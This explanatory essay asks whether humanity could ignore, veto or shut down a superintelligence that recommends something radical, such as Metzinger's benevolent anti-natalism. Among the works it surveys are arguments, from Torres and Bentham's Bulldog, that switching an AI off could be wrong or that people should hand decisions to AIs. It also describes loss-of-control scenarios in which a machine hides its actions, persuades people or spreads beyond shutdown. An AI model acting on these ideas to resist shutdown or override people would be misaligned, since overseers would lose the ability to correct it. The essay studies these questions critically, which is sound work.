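# Could humanity ignore or stop a superintelligent machine that recommends a radical course for its future?

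## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all intellectual fields. Suppose that people had built one and had come to trust it after years of good advice, and that it then told them to stop having children. *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), describes a case like this as a thought experiment. The question is whether people could disregard such a recommendation, and whether they could stop the machine if it, or the people who believed it, went ahead anyway. The same question applies to other radical recommendations, such as handing humanity's future to artificial successors.

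### Ignoring, refusing and shutting down

A recommendation is an output about what people should do. It has no effect until someone, or the machine itself, acts on it. Enactment means carrying the recommendation out.

The easiest response is to ignore the recommendation. People go on having children as before, which takes no organisation or technical skill. But this works only while carrying out the recommendation depends on the people ignoring it. A couple can ignore advice about having children whatever their neighbours decide, but a parliament cannot protect its citizens by ignoring a course that other governments, or the machine, have already begun.

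A veto is a deliberate refusal that people give before a plan is under way. It succeeds only if the plan reaches people with the authority to reject it before anything irreversible happens, and if whoever would have carried it out respects their decision. An override sets aside or reverses a particular output of a system that keeps running. It requires more of people than a veto does, because they must find out what the system did, judge that it was wrong, and still be able to undo it.

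Shutdown ends the system's operation altogether. People need access to every place where the system runs, and they must be willing to lose whatever else it was doing for them. The second requirement could become harder to meet over time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Solving fraction problems is very different from running a hospital or a power grid, but the trials give a reason to expect that a society would find shutdown harder the longer it had relied on the machine.

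Under containment, unlike shutdown, the system keeps running, but people prevent it from affecting the outside world in ways they have not allowed. Deference means letting another party's judgement decide. People defer to a machine when they follow its advice because the machine gave it, and a machine defers to people when it halts because they told it to.

### A machine that advises and a machine that acts

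How much any of these responses can achieve depends on what the machine can do. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An agent takes actions itself, for example by running software, sending messages or spending money.

| Response | Against an oracle | Against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Enough, provided nobody else enacts the advice | Leaves the machine free to go ahead |
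| Veto | Binds the people who would otherwise enact the advice | Works if the machine waits for approval, or if people can block it |
| Override | People drop a policy they adopted on the machine's advice | People reverse an action while the machine goes on running |
| Shutdown | Ends new advice, while the old advice stays in circulation | Ends new actions, provided no copy keeps running |

An oracle's advice can affect the world only through people, but that may not make the oracle easy to refuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, includes social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. By that definition, a superintelligent oracle would be better at making a case than any human advocate. The definition doesn't settle whether it could persuade a whole population not to have children.

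The statistician I. J. Good saw early on that a machine's advice could carry authority. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected intelligent machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions", which would be effective if they were sensible and came out of impressive-looking boxes. He wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such "futuristic oracle", controlled by the United Nations. Yet in the same essay, an American and a Russian machine meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, acting as agents rather than oracles. The distinction between oracle and agent is no clearer in practice, because a language model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody connects it to tools, and the people who do so may not think of it as a major step.

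### "Unplug it": the early history of an answer

The obvious reply is that people can always turn the machine off. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned the idea in a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He spent most of the talk defending the view that a digital computer could, with the right program, behave like a brain. Near the end he discussed why people dislike that view. The main reason he gave was that a thinking machine might think better than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel "greatly humbled".

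Turing mentioned the power switch as an aside, in a sentence about human pride. He did not argue that switching off would work, or explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment to do it. Earlier in the talk he gave some reason to doubt that they would, pointing out that people who give a machine its orders need not know what the consequences will be, just as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and said it would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all.

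Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated the timing of human intervention as the central problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He argued that because machines perform many tasks far faster than people do, people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Their criticism, though always possible in theory, then comes too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

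The argument does not require a machine cleverer than people. Wiener's evidence was programs that learned checkers and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. A working switch is not enough either, because the owners of a fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". They are like patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in.

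This applies well to an agent that acts in seconds or conceals what it is doing, but less well to a population that gives up reproduction by choice. That would take decades, and people could change their minds until the youngest of them were too old to have children. Even so, people may not stop a slow process in time. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

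People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener also thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He supposed that many Greek philosophers owned by less intelligent Romans must have ended up directing their masters. They could have done so through advice, without weapons, so the comparison is a warning about oracles as much as about agents. But it rests on a guess about Roman households and assumes that a machine would have purposes of its own.

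*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

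Good's proviso requires a docile machine, but he did not say how to make one. The instructions for controlling the machine would also be a recommendation from it, which people would have to accept largely on trust, since by hypothesis it understands the problem better than they do. The advice would be sound if the machine really were docile, but then people would hardly need an off switch, and they should not rely on the advice if the machine only appeared docile. One way out would be to check the advice by a method that does not depend on the machine being docile.

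Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon, and it estimates the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". The paper also lists, as an open ethical problem, whether people should dismantle such a machine once it is obsolete. Anyone who shared these views would have reasons to hesitate before switching the machine off, even if doing so were technically possible.

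### Four conditions for a successful refusal

The early writers were mostly concerned with whether people could act in time. A refusal of the kind at issue needs more than that. It has four conditions:

1. People notice in time what the machine is recommending or doing, and where it leads.
2. They want to refuse.
3. Enough of them agree to act together.
4. They have the means to make the refusal effective.

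Some responses depend on fewer of the conditions than others. A couple who want to ignore an oracle's advice about children need little more than that wish. Shutting down an agent that works across many countries requires all four conditions, so the overall chance of success can be poor even when each condition is fairly likely to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it held (an invented figure), the shutdown would succeed about 41% of the time. A hostile and capable machine could also undermine every condition by hiding its actions, persuading people, setting them against one another, or spreading until it could not be shut down from any single place.

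Chin and colleagues arrive at a similar list from cybernetics and management theory. They define being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. That requires the ability to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and parts whose goals fit together. A group can fail at the outset because its members cannot come together to choose a goal. They also hold that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, even if no machine gains control. If they are right, any of the four conditions can fail without an opponent, simply because people are slow, dependent or divided.

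In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats this as emergency planning and splits the first condition into detecting that something is wrong and then verifying it. Gruetzemacher warns that some events could move faster than people can make decisions. The paper also allows that people might depend on AI so heavily that they could not collectively decide to switch it off, even if the switches still worked. Some means of stopping an AI can disappear before any emergency starts. For example, once a developer publishes open weights, meaning a model's learned parameters for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

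When people permanently lose the ability to refuse a machine, the usual term is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply it to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, people who accept a machine's advice have not lost control if they can still reverse the decision. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as one way of losing it, alongside the more familiar scenario of systems that actively undermine the measures meant to control them. Humanity might therefore lose control gradually, by deferring to the machine on one question after another, without the machine ever seizing it.

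No one can test the four conditions on a superintelligence, because none exists. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no system surpasses the best people in every field. According to the Singapore document, the evidence on present systems' ability to escape control concerns particular component capabilities and does not show that those systems could cause a full loss of control.

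Each kind of evidence therefore covers only some of the conditions. Thought experiments address whether people would want to refuse and whether they would have good grounds to. Computability theory, the mathematics of what no program can work out, concerns noticing, because it sets limits on predicting a program's harm before the program runs. Decision theory concerns the means, because it covers when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. Surveys, along with experiments on persuasion and obedience, measure the wish to refuse and how well it withstands a machine's influence. Laws determine who has the authority to refuse on behalf of others, which is part of agreeing to act. Feasibility studies of large-scale shutdown also address the means. Only the record of real systems that people overruled, followed or withdrew shows several conditions together, and every machine in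 that record was far weaker than the one in question. The mathematical results do not depend on how capable the machine is, but they hold only as far as their assumptions fit it.

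## Thought experiments: a benevolent machine that recommends the end of humanity

People who refused a machine's advice to stop having children might say that the machine had misjudged the facts, that its builders had given it bad goals, or that it cared more about itself than about them. Metzinger designed a scenario that rules out all three reasons, which raises the question of whether people could still have good grounds to refuse.

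### How the machine reaches its conclusion

The machine in the scenario surpasses people in every field, including moral reasoning, and its creators acknowledge this. They regard its authority on ethical questions as an established fact. It is also benevolent: it respects human interests and the values its makers originally gave it, and it already helps people with political advice and social planning. Metzinger therefore says that the scenario contains no alignment problem, meaning the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The machine's reasoning has six steps:

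1. One of humanity's highest values is the happiness of all sentient beings, and the machine accepts it.
2. The machine's research finds that conscious creatures suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they could ever discover for themselves. Almost none of them reach even a neutral balance over a lifetime.
3. Suffering is more than happiness with the sign reversed. It brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. People dimly recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier.
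4. People therefore already hold, without ever having put it into words, a value that ranks above happiness, which is to keep suffering to a minimum.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring people into existence. Anti-natalists want people to stop having children so that humanity comes to a peaceful end, and they generally do not ask for anyone to be killed.

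Metzinger holds that there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, and that sentences about what people ought to do are neither true nor false. The machine instead starts from people's intuitions and looks for the best way to make them consistent. That makes its conclusion harder to dismiss as alien, because it is supposed to follow from what people care about. But most people also have a strong intuition that humanity should continue, and the machine must account for that one too. Metzinger needs a reason to discount it while keeping the intuition about suffering.

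### Existence bias

Metzinger's reason is what he calls "existence bias". Evolution produced creatures that will do almost anything to go on existing, and that treat survival as the default goal whenever they are uncertain, even when this is irrational. He compares the bias to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. A fully rational machine would lack it, and would end its own existence without difficulty if it saw good reason to. He thinks most people could never accept the conclusion that their own existence should end, however good the machine's arguments were.

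Metzinger acknowledges that evolution also gave people their aversion to pain, so an evolutionary origin cannot by itself discredit the wish to continue without also discrediting that aversion. He would have to show separately that the wish distorts people's judgement and the aversion does not. He also defines the bias as concerning a creature's own existence, which a halt to births does not threaten. People who rejected the machine's advice might want children, or care about a language, a science or a family that needs future people to carry it on. Metzinger could reply that the craving for existence extends to these things, but then almost any attachment to the future would count as a bias, and he would have assumed what he needed to prove.

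The argument has another gap between its third and fourth steps. Even if suffering is more urgent than happiness, happiness can still count for something. Metzinger recognizes this and asks whether the machine would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority. If the priority is only relative, enough happiness could make up for the suffering in a life, and the conclusion depends on the machine finding that lives almost never contain enough.

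That finding is an empirical premise, and Metzinger says it "might be false". He adds that people might be able to make it false, since meditation, new drugs or brain technology could give human lives a positive balance, and the machine might help to redesign human brains. He calls this Scenario 2. Wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts that a superintelligence could free them. But they would also still suffer after human extinction, and the only species on Earth that might one day have helped them would be gone. So people could reject the recommendation and ask the machine to work on Scenario 2 without disputing that suffering matters most.

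Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not as a prediction, and assigns it no probability. He uses it to show that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism out of compassion. To show this, he only has to describe the case without contradicting himself, which is possible for many extremely unlikely scenarios.

He also leaves it unclear whether the machine carries out its conclusion or only recommends it. In one passage it "decides to act benevolently", which suggests that it enacts the plan itself. At the end of the essay it only tries to convince people, gently, that the time has come to stop. People could ignore the advice, but if the machine acted, they would have to stop it.

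Metzinger thinks it is easy to predict that humanity would "immediately declare war" on such a machine. War would make sense if the machine acted on its recommendation, or if people feared that it would, but people can reject advice without a war. His only evidence for the prediction is existence bias. The prediction also fits badly with his premise that people accept the machine's moral authority as an established fact, because some of them would presumably side with it. The war might then be between people who accept the recommendation and people who don't. Many people would want to refuse, but humanity would lack the agreement needed to do so.

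### Who decided what "ethics" means

Gloor (2017), in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, raised a different problem, about how the machine came to have its view of ethics. Gloor is sympathetic to much of the scenario, granting that there are many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and finding substantial merit in the idea of existence bias. But Gloor suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. People use the word "ethics" loosely and in different ways, so whoever builds the machine has to choose among several ways of making it precise.

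If the builders have the machine infer people's values from how they behave, it could never find that their choices are biased, because it takes those choices as the measure of their values. Since people keep having children, the machine would conclude that they value having them. The builders could instead tell the machine to work out what people would want if they were better informed, more principled and less hypocritical. That method could lead to anti-natalism or to some other conclusion, because a person's desires conflict and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. Training the machine on examples of good and bad conduct leaves the problem of deciding what is good to whoever picks and labels the examples.

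The same superintelligence with the same data could therefore recommend extinction under one set-up and large families under another. Greater intelligence would not remove the difference, because the machine applies its intelligence to the question its builders gave it. Metzinger's own view that there are no moral facts makes the objection stronger. A clever enough machine might find such facts from any starting point if they existed, but without them its conclusion is only as good as the procedure that led to it.

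Gloor accepts that people might embrace even a shocking result if the machine could persuade them, by honest argument, that it matched what they cared about on reflection. In Metzinger's scenario the machine cannot persuade them, so they must either trust how they set it up and accept that they are too short-sighted to see that it is right, or trust their own conviction that the outcome is unacceptable. Gloor does not say which they should choose, but points out that those who trust their own conviction can say that the machine never really investigated human values. It only worked out one interpretation of what people "should" value, based on judgement calls its makers made without asking anyone else.

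Before building the machine, people could also stipulate as an axiom that humanity should continue, and that the machine must never classify this wish as a bias. This would be a veto in the strict sense, given before any plan exists. But people have had serious moral blind spots before, and if this wish is another one, the axiom would prevent the machine from ever showing it to them. On the other hand, an inquiry with no fixed points might arrive at a kind of "progress" that had nothing to do with what people now mean by ethics. Gloor would prefer a cooperative project that seeks the broadest possible support. That most probably rules out universal anti-natalism, though it leaves room for Scenario 2.

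### How suspicious the recommendation should make people

Gloor's choice can be put in terms of probability, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that people think their adviser is 5% likely to be flawed, meaning that its makers set it up wrongly. A flawed adviser would recommend extinction with probability 0.2, and a sound one with probability 0.001. The adviser then recommends extinction. The probability that it is flawed becomes

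(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.01 ÷ 0.01095, or about 91%.

Among 100,000 such advisers, 5,000 would be flawed, and 1,000 of those would recommend extinction. Of the 95,000 sound ones, only 95 would. Somebody who hears the recommendation therefore has about a 91% chance of listening to a flawed adviser, even though only 5% of advisers are flawed.

A defender of Metzinger's machine would dispute the figure of 0.001. If existence bias has led people to badly underestimate how often a sound adviser would recommend extinction, the right figure might be 0.1. In that case, 9,500 of the sound advisers would recommend extinction, and the probability that an adviser that recommends it is flawed would be only about 10%. People who are 90% confident in 0.001 but think there is a 10% chance that bias has misled them and the right figure is 0.1 should use the weighted average, 0.0109.

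| Chance that a sound adviser would recommend extinction | Chance that this adviser is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.0109 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

Two people can hear the same recommendation, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how likely a sound adviser is to recommend the end of humanity. That likelihood depends largely on whether ending humanity could be right, which is what they wanted the adviser to tell them. Bayes' rule cannot settle the dispute, but it does show that a one-in-ten suspicion of one's own existence bias is enough to turn near-certainty that the adviser is flawed into even odds.

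Evidence about the adviser could help, because it would change the 5%. To bring the result down to one half while keeping the figure of 0.001, people would need to have started out thinking that the adviser had only about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. Years of good advice might give them only some of that confidence, because an adviser can be excellent on taxes and vaccines and still have a badly specified view of ethics. Metzinger avoids the difficulty by assuming that the people in his thought experiment regard the machine's moral authority as established. That amounts to setting the chance of a flaw at zero, and no recommendation could then raise it. If they went to war with the machine anyway, they would be acting against their own stated belief.

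The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about whether the adviser is flawed. If Gloor is right that "ethics" has no single correct specification, "flawed" may mean only that the adviser follows a specification its listeners would not have chosen. Even a 10% chance of a flaw is a lot when the decision cannot be reversed. If the machine is right, another generation of births would mean more lives with more bad in them than good, but if it is wrong, following its advice would prevent every later generation from existing. People who took both possibilities seriously would have reason to keep checking for some time before following the advice.

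### The case for deferring to the machine

The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives the simplest argument for doing as the machine says, which is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. People already reason this way about doctors and engineers, but they can check a doctor's advice against what happens to patients, and they have no comparable way to check whether humanity should continue.

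Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, argue from safety. People do terrible things to each other and to other sentient creatures, and they easily ignore the suffering of strangers. A superintelligence with ordinary human morals would therefore be dangerous, so people should want one that is morally better than they are. Price and Vold conclude that general intelligence and moral authority seem to go together. They see two difficulties. First, people would have to tell the machine what to aim for when they are confused about it themselves, which is close to Gloor's objection. Second, if they succeeded, they might lose their autonomy and end up living in "a well-curated moral zoo". This trade-off already exists on a small scale. An AI that allocated a health system's resources might do it more fairly than people can, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

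If Price and Vold are right, people cannot escape Metzinger's problem by building a machine with no moral views. A machine that is morally better than people will sometimes give them unwelcome advice. But people can give it authority over some questions and keep others for themselves. For example, they could let it stop them neglecting strangers without letting it decide whether there will be any more people.

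The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a much stronger proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions because AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult judgements, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The AIs should keep revising their values in response to argument, so that they do not make this century's moral beliefs permanent. The essay compares handing decisions to AIs with representative democracy, in which citizens also give power to others.

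Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject correct moral answers if they keep control. They would often disbelieve an AI that told them something unwelcome about ethics, and even those who believed it might not care enough to act. Metzinger expects much the same of people with existence bias. Bentham's Bulldog sees this resistance as a reason to take the decision away from them. The essay also sketches a compromise in which present human values govern the nearby region of space and AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. People could then defer to the machine on most of the universe and still refuse its advice about themselves.

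Before any of this happens, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. They should also have stable preferences, be better at philosophy than the best human beings, and have proved themselves on lower-stakes work such as running a company. An AI's results can show whether it runs a company well, but they are little evidence of whether it is right about extinction. To test philosophical ability, the essay suggests surveying professional philosophers. People would then be using human judgement to decide when to stop relying on it. This is hard to avoid, but philosophers who share a bias could rate a machine poorly because it lacks that bias.

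People who defer to a very intelligent machine also assume that it has good aims, or at least that it reports its conclusions honestly. Dung (2024) argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that intelligence does not guarantee this. A machine could know which goals are morally right and still have no reason to adopt them. Dung's example is a footballer who wants his team to win. Changing that goal might lead him to join the other side, so the change would be a mistake judged by his current goal. A superintelligence with a bad goal would usually keep it for the same reason, however well it understood ethics. Metzinger's stipulation that the machine is benevolent is therefore a large assumption, and people in the real world would have to establish its benevolence before giving its moral advice any special weight. Yet Dung also remarks that if extinction were the morally best outcome,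 people "arguably should not resist".

Somebody could accept that the universe would be better off without people and still take humanity's side. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that there are moral truths and that they favour maximising pleasure wherever it can exist. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses the passage to describe how the designers of a superintelligence might have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

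### When unplugging the machine would be wrong

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, argued that the machine's own happiness could make it wrong to switch the machine off. The argument makes the utilitarian assumption that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness among sentient beings on Earth. It also assumes that a single superintelligence could be happier than all human beings put together, much as one might think that a person's happiness outweighs that of all the world's ants. Torres calls the first assumption debatable and the second plausible.

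If both hold, unplugging the machine destroys more happiness than it saves. Torres applies this even to a machine that enjoys torturing and killing people, and concludes that within a utilitarian framework the most ethical course would be to let it do so. A machine that gets its happiness from making paperclips might also be entitled to use people as raw material, if the happiness it gained exceeded the misery it caused.

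*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives a more concrete version, based on the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. Suppose the resources needed to make a hundred people happy could instead make a million of these beings ten times happier. Total happiness would be 100,000 times greater, and any system trained to maximise wellbeing might rate replacing humanity as a substantial improvement. It could recommend this without malice or any error in its arithmetic.

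Torres's argument is almost the reverse of Metzinger's. Metzinger's machine recommends that humanity end because there is too much suffering, and would be willing to end itself too. The machine in Torres's argument has a claim to go on running because of how much it enjoys itself. That claim requires the machine to be conscious, which intelligence alone does not establish. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin argues on anti-natalist grounds that people have a moral obligation not to create such beings. Anti-natalism can therefore count against handing the future to artificial successors as well as against having children.

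Many people would say that a theory must be wrong if it tells them to submit to a torturer who enjoys it enough. Rejecting a theory because its conclusion is intolerable is a respectable way to argue in ethics, and people could reject Metzinger's machine on the same grounds. He would say that existence bias makes such reactions unreliable. The torture case is easier to reject, however, because the objection does not depend on wanting humanity to continue. Someone who thought that humanity should die out could still object to torturing anyone.

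### Letting an algorithm choose the successors

The machine in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* recommends an end that people could avoid, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider an unavoidable one, caused for example by runaway climate change or incurable viruses. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value, and they want to save some of that value by building humanoid robots that carry on human traits and memories. There would probably be too few robots for everyone to have a successor. Somebody would have to decide whom to copy, whether to exclude criminals, whether to favour the young or those with the richest experience, and which traits to remove.

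Lavazza and Vilaça propose to leave these decisions to an "ultimate algorithm", a machine-learning system trained by the best available experts under the supervision of the whole world community. They argue that cultures and religions disagree too deeply for voting to produce an answer in time. People already rely on experts for questions that democratic procedures handle badly, and the algorithm would be a kind of super-expert. They concede that this sacrifices other values for efficiency, but reply that people could vote to use the algorithm. They also concede that training data and designers can be biased, and they ask for a system that is fair, performs well on new cases, and uses reasoning that people can inspect.

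A vote of this kind would be a real act of consent, which answers part of the democratic objection. But people would be authorising the procedure before anyone knew what it would choose. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that no one could correct a bad choice once humanity was extinct, and they treat this as a reason to choose well by using the algorithm. It is at least as good a reason to let people reject the algorithm's answer before it is carried out. Gloor's objection also applies, because training the system to favour "prosocial attitudes" and non-violence already settles part of what makes a good successor. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves wonder whether a population of kind, submissive robots would make a good society.

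None of this supports a recommendation to die out, since Lavazza and Vilaça want to prevent extinction if they can. But they also suggest that algorithms could guide collective choices well before extinction is a threat, because people cooperate so poorly on problems like climate change. A society that did this would get used to deferring to algorithms on large questions long before it received a recommendation it wanted to refuse.

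### Which views of extinction support a refusal

Whether people have good grounds to refuse also depends on what, if anything, is bad about extinction. On one view, only how it happens can be bad. Extinction that involves suffering or cuts lives short is as bad as that suffering and those deaths. If everybody freely decided not to have children, nobody would be wronged and there would be nothing to regret. Somebody with this view would not object to Metzinger's machine as long as it persuaded people honestly and let them decide for themselves.

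Even a voluntary end might not be painless. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and many people might lose heart if they knew that nothing they cared about would outlast them. David Benatar, the best-known living anti-natalist, allows that having some more children might be justified to phase humanity out more gently.

Others think extinction would be a loss in itself, even if it came about peacefully. There would be no more happy lives, and art, science and many unfinished projects would end. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with individual celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. People who agree with him can refuse the machine's recommendation even if everyone else has accepted it. But some of them count artificial descendants as part of humanity. They would reject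 Metzinger's recommendation but might accept one to hand the future to machines, if the machines had lives worth caring about.

A third group believes that a world without people would be better, because of human suffering or the damage people do to other species. They would welcome the recommendation, but nearly all of them reject killing, and most want humanity to end only through people's own decisions.

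| What matters about extinction | Everyone freely stops having children | A machine imposes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only how it happens | No objection | Refuse |
| The loss of everything that would have followed | Refuse | Refuse |
| An empty world would be better | Accept | Nearly all refuse |

These groups disagree about the advice, but almost all of them oppose enforcing it. People therefore don't have to settle the ethics of extinction before they stop a machine that is forcing it on them. The main exception is the kind of utilitarian reasoning Torres described, in which enough happiness on the machine's side can justify anything it does. Advice that people accept freely is a harder case, and it depends on what counts as free acceptance. If the machine had deceived or manipulated them, even those who care only about how extinction happens would have grounds to object. Experiments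 can test how well a machine could persuade people.

### The Last Judge

Long before Metzinger's essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed keeping one final human veto over a machine's moral conclusions. The paper, by a researcher on AI safety, sets out a plan for what a superintelligence should aim at. Yudkowsky distinguishes what people decide from what they want. Suppose that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a superintelligence should do for humanity what giving Fred box B would do for him. It would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

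A machine built to this plan could arrive at Metzinger's conclusion if better-informed people would see their own existence as a harm. Yudkowsky included some protection against that. The machine was to work out whether people would want it to act on their extrapolated wishes, and to shut itself down if they would not. He also suggested that it should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent something, and meet a much higher standard still before acting for reasons that people today could not understand. By that standard, an incomprehensible argument for ending humanity would carry little weight. But he took these rules out of the initial design while writing the paper, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

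He remained worried that the plan might work exactly as designed and still do harm. The programmers might therefore want to look at the predicted outcome before they set the machine irrevocably in motion, or appoint a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" to look at it for them. The judge would see the world the machine would create, might read the machine's justifications, and could then answer only yes or no. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge sees weeping, bereaved parents alongside learned moral arguments for what has happened to their children.

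The answer is so short to limit the judge's power. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". Programmers who could edit the result would impose their own values on everyone, but a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before. Repeated refusals would give the programmers some power to steer, because they could keep rejecting outcomes until they got one they liked, so Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts.

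The veto protects people if the design does not work as intended, or if humanity's extrapolated wishes turn out to be cruel. He took seriously the possibility that 80% of people, even after extrapolation, would vote to strip the other 20% of any say. He did not want to rule this out by writing a list of rights into the machine, because he expected to get some of them wrong, so the judge was the remaining safeguard.

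He also doubted whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will contain something that appals people today. The judge must therefore work out whether an outcome is horrifying because it is wrong or because it is unfamiliar. A Last Judge who saw Metzinger's outcome would have to make Gloor's choice alone, on everyone's behalf, while subject to whatever existence bias people have.

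The timing is also a problem, because the judge rules before the machine starts, while Metzinger's machine reaches its conclusion after people have come to rely on it. The judge could reject that conclusion only if the prediction already included it. Yudkowsky thought that someone must eventually make the last decision and set the machine running for good. After that, people could refuse only if the machine let them or if they could force it to stop. Whether a machine would accept a veto is a question for decision theory.

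*The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea leaves much of the danger in place. The off switch might fail. Reckless people who were sure they had found the right goal might remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, they suspected a fault, and a rival team was about to release something worse. In each case, the project might have gone that far only because everyone trusted the safeguard.

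The post's longest argument is about a variant in which the veto belongs to an extrapolated version of a person, wiser than the original. If the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, their procedure might produce something subtly different from that person. This being might understand that the machine's goal is terrible and still approve the launch, because it feels that something not quite human has no right to overrule a human project. Yudkowsky's original judge, an ordinary person, would not have that scruple, though the simpler failures could happen with either judge. The post does not reject the veto, and compares it to a seatbelt, which is worth having unless the driver believes that it makes crashes harmless.

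Either kind of judge also depends on a reliable preview. Yudkowsky accepted that no machine could predict humanity's future in full, but he hoped one could predict the broad features well enough. If the preview left out the harm, or if nobody could foresee it, the judge would approve the launch in good faith.

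## Computability theory: whether harm can be predicted and blocked in advance

A Last Judge needs a reliable preview of what the machine will do. Ideally, a checking program would examine the machine before anyone started it and always report correctly whether it would harm people. Computability theory shows that no checker can do this for every possible program. The theorem is sound, but some people have concluded much more from it about superintelligence than it supports.

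### Programs that may never stop

The following program is a version of one in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026):

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The program checks each even number in turn, starting with 4, and stops only if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. It does not stop at 4, 6 or 8, for example, because 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3 and 8 is 3 + 5. Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. These four lines are easy to understand, but nobody knows whether the program ever stops. Running it would settle the question only if it did stop, because however long it had been running, it might still stop later.

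The halting problem is to find one procedure that can take any program and any input and always determine, in a finite time, whether the program would eventually stop. Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an infallible predictor existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what is predicted, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The predictor is wrong in both cases, so an infallible one cannot exist.

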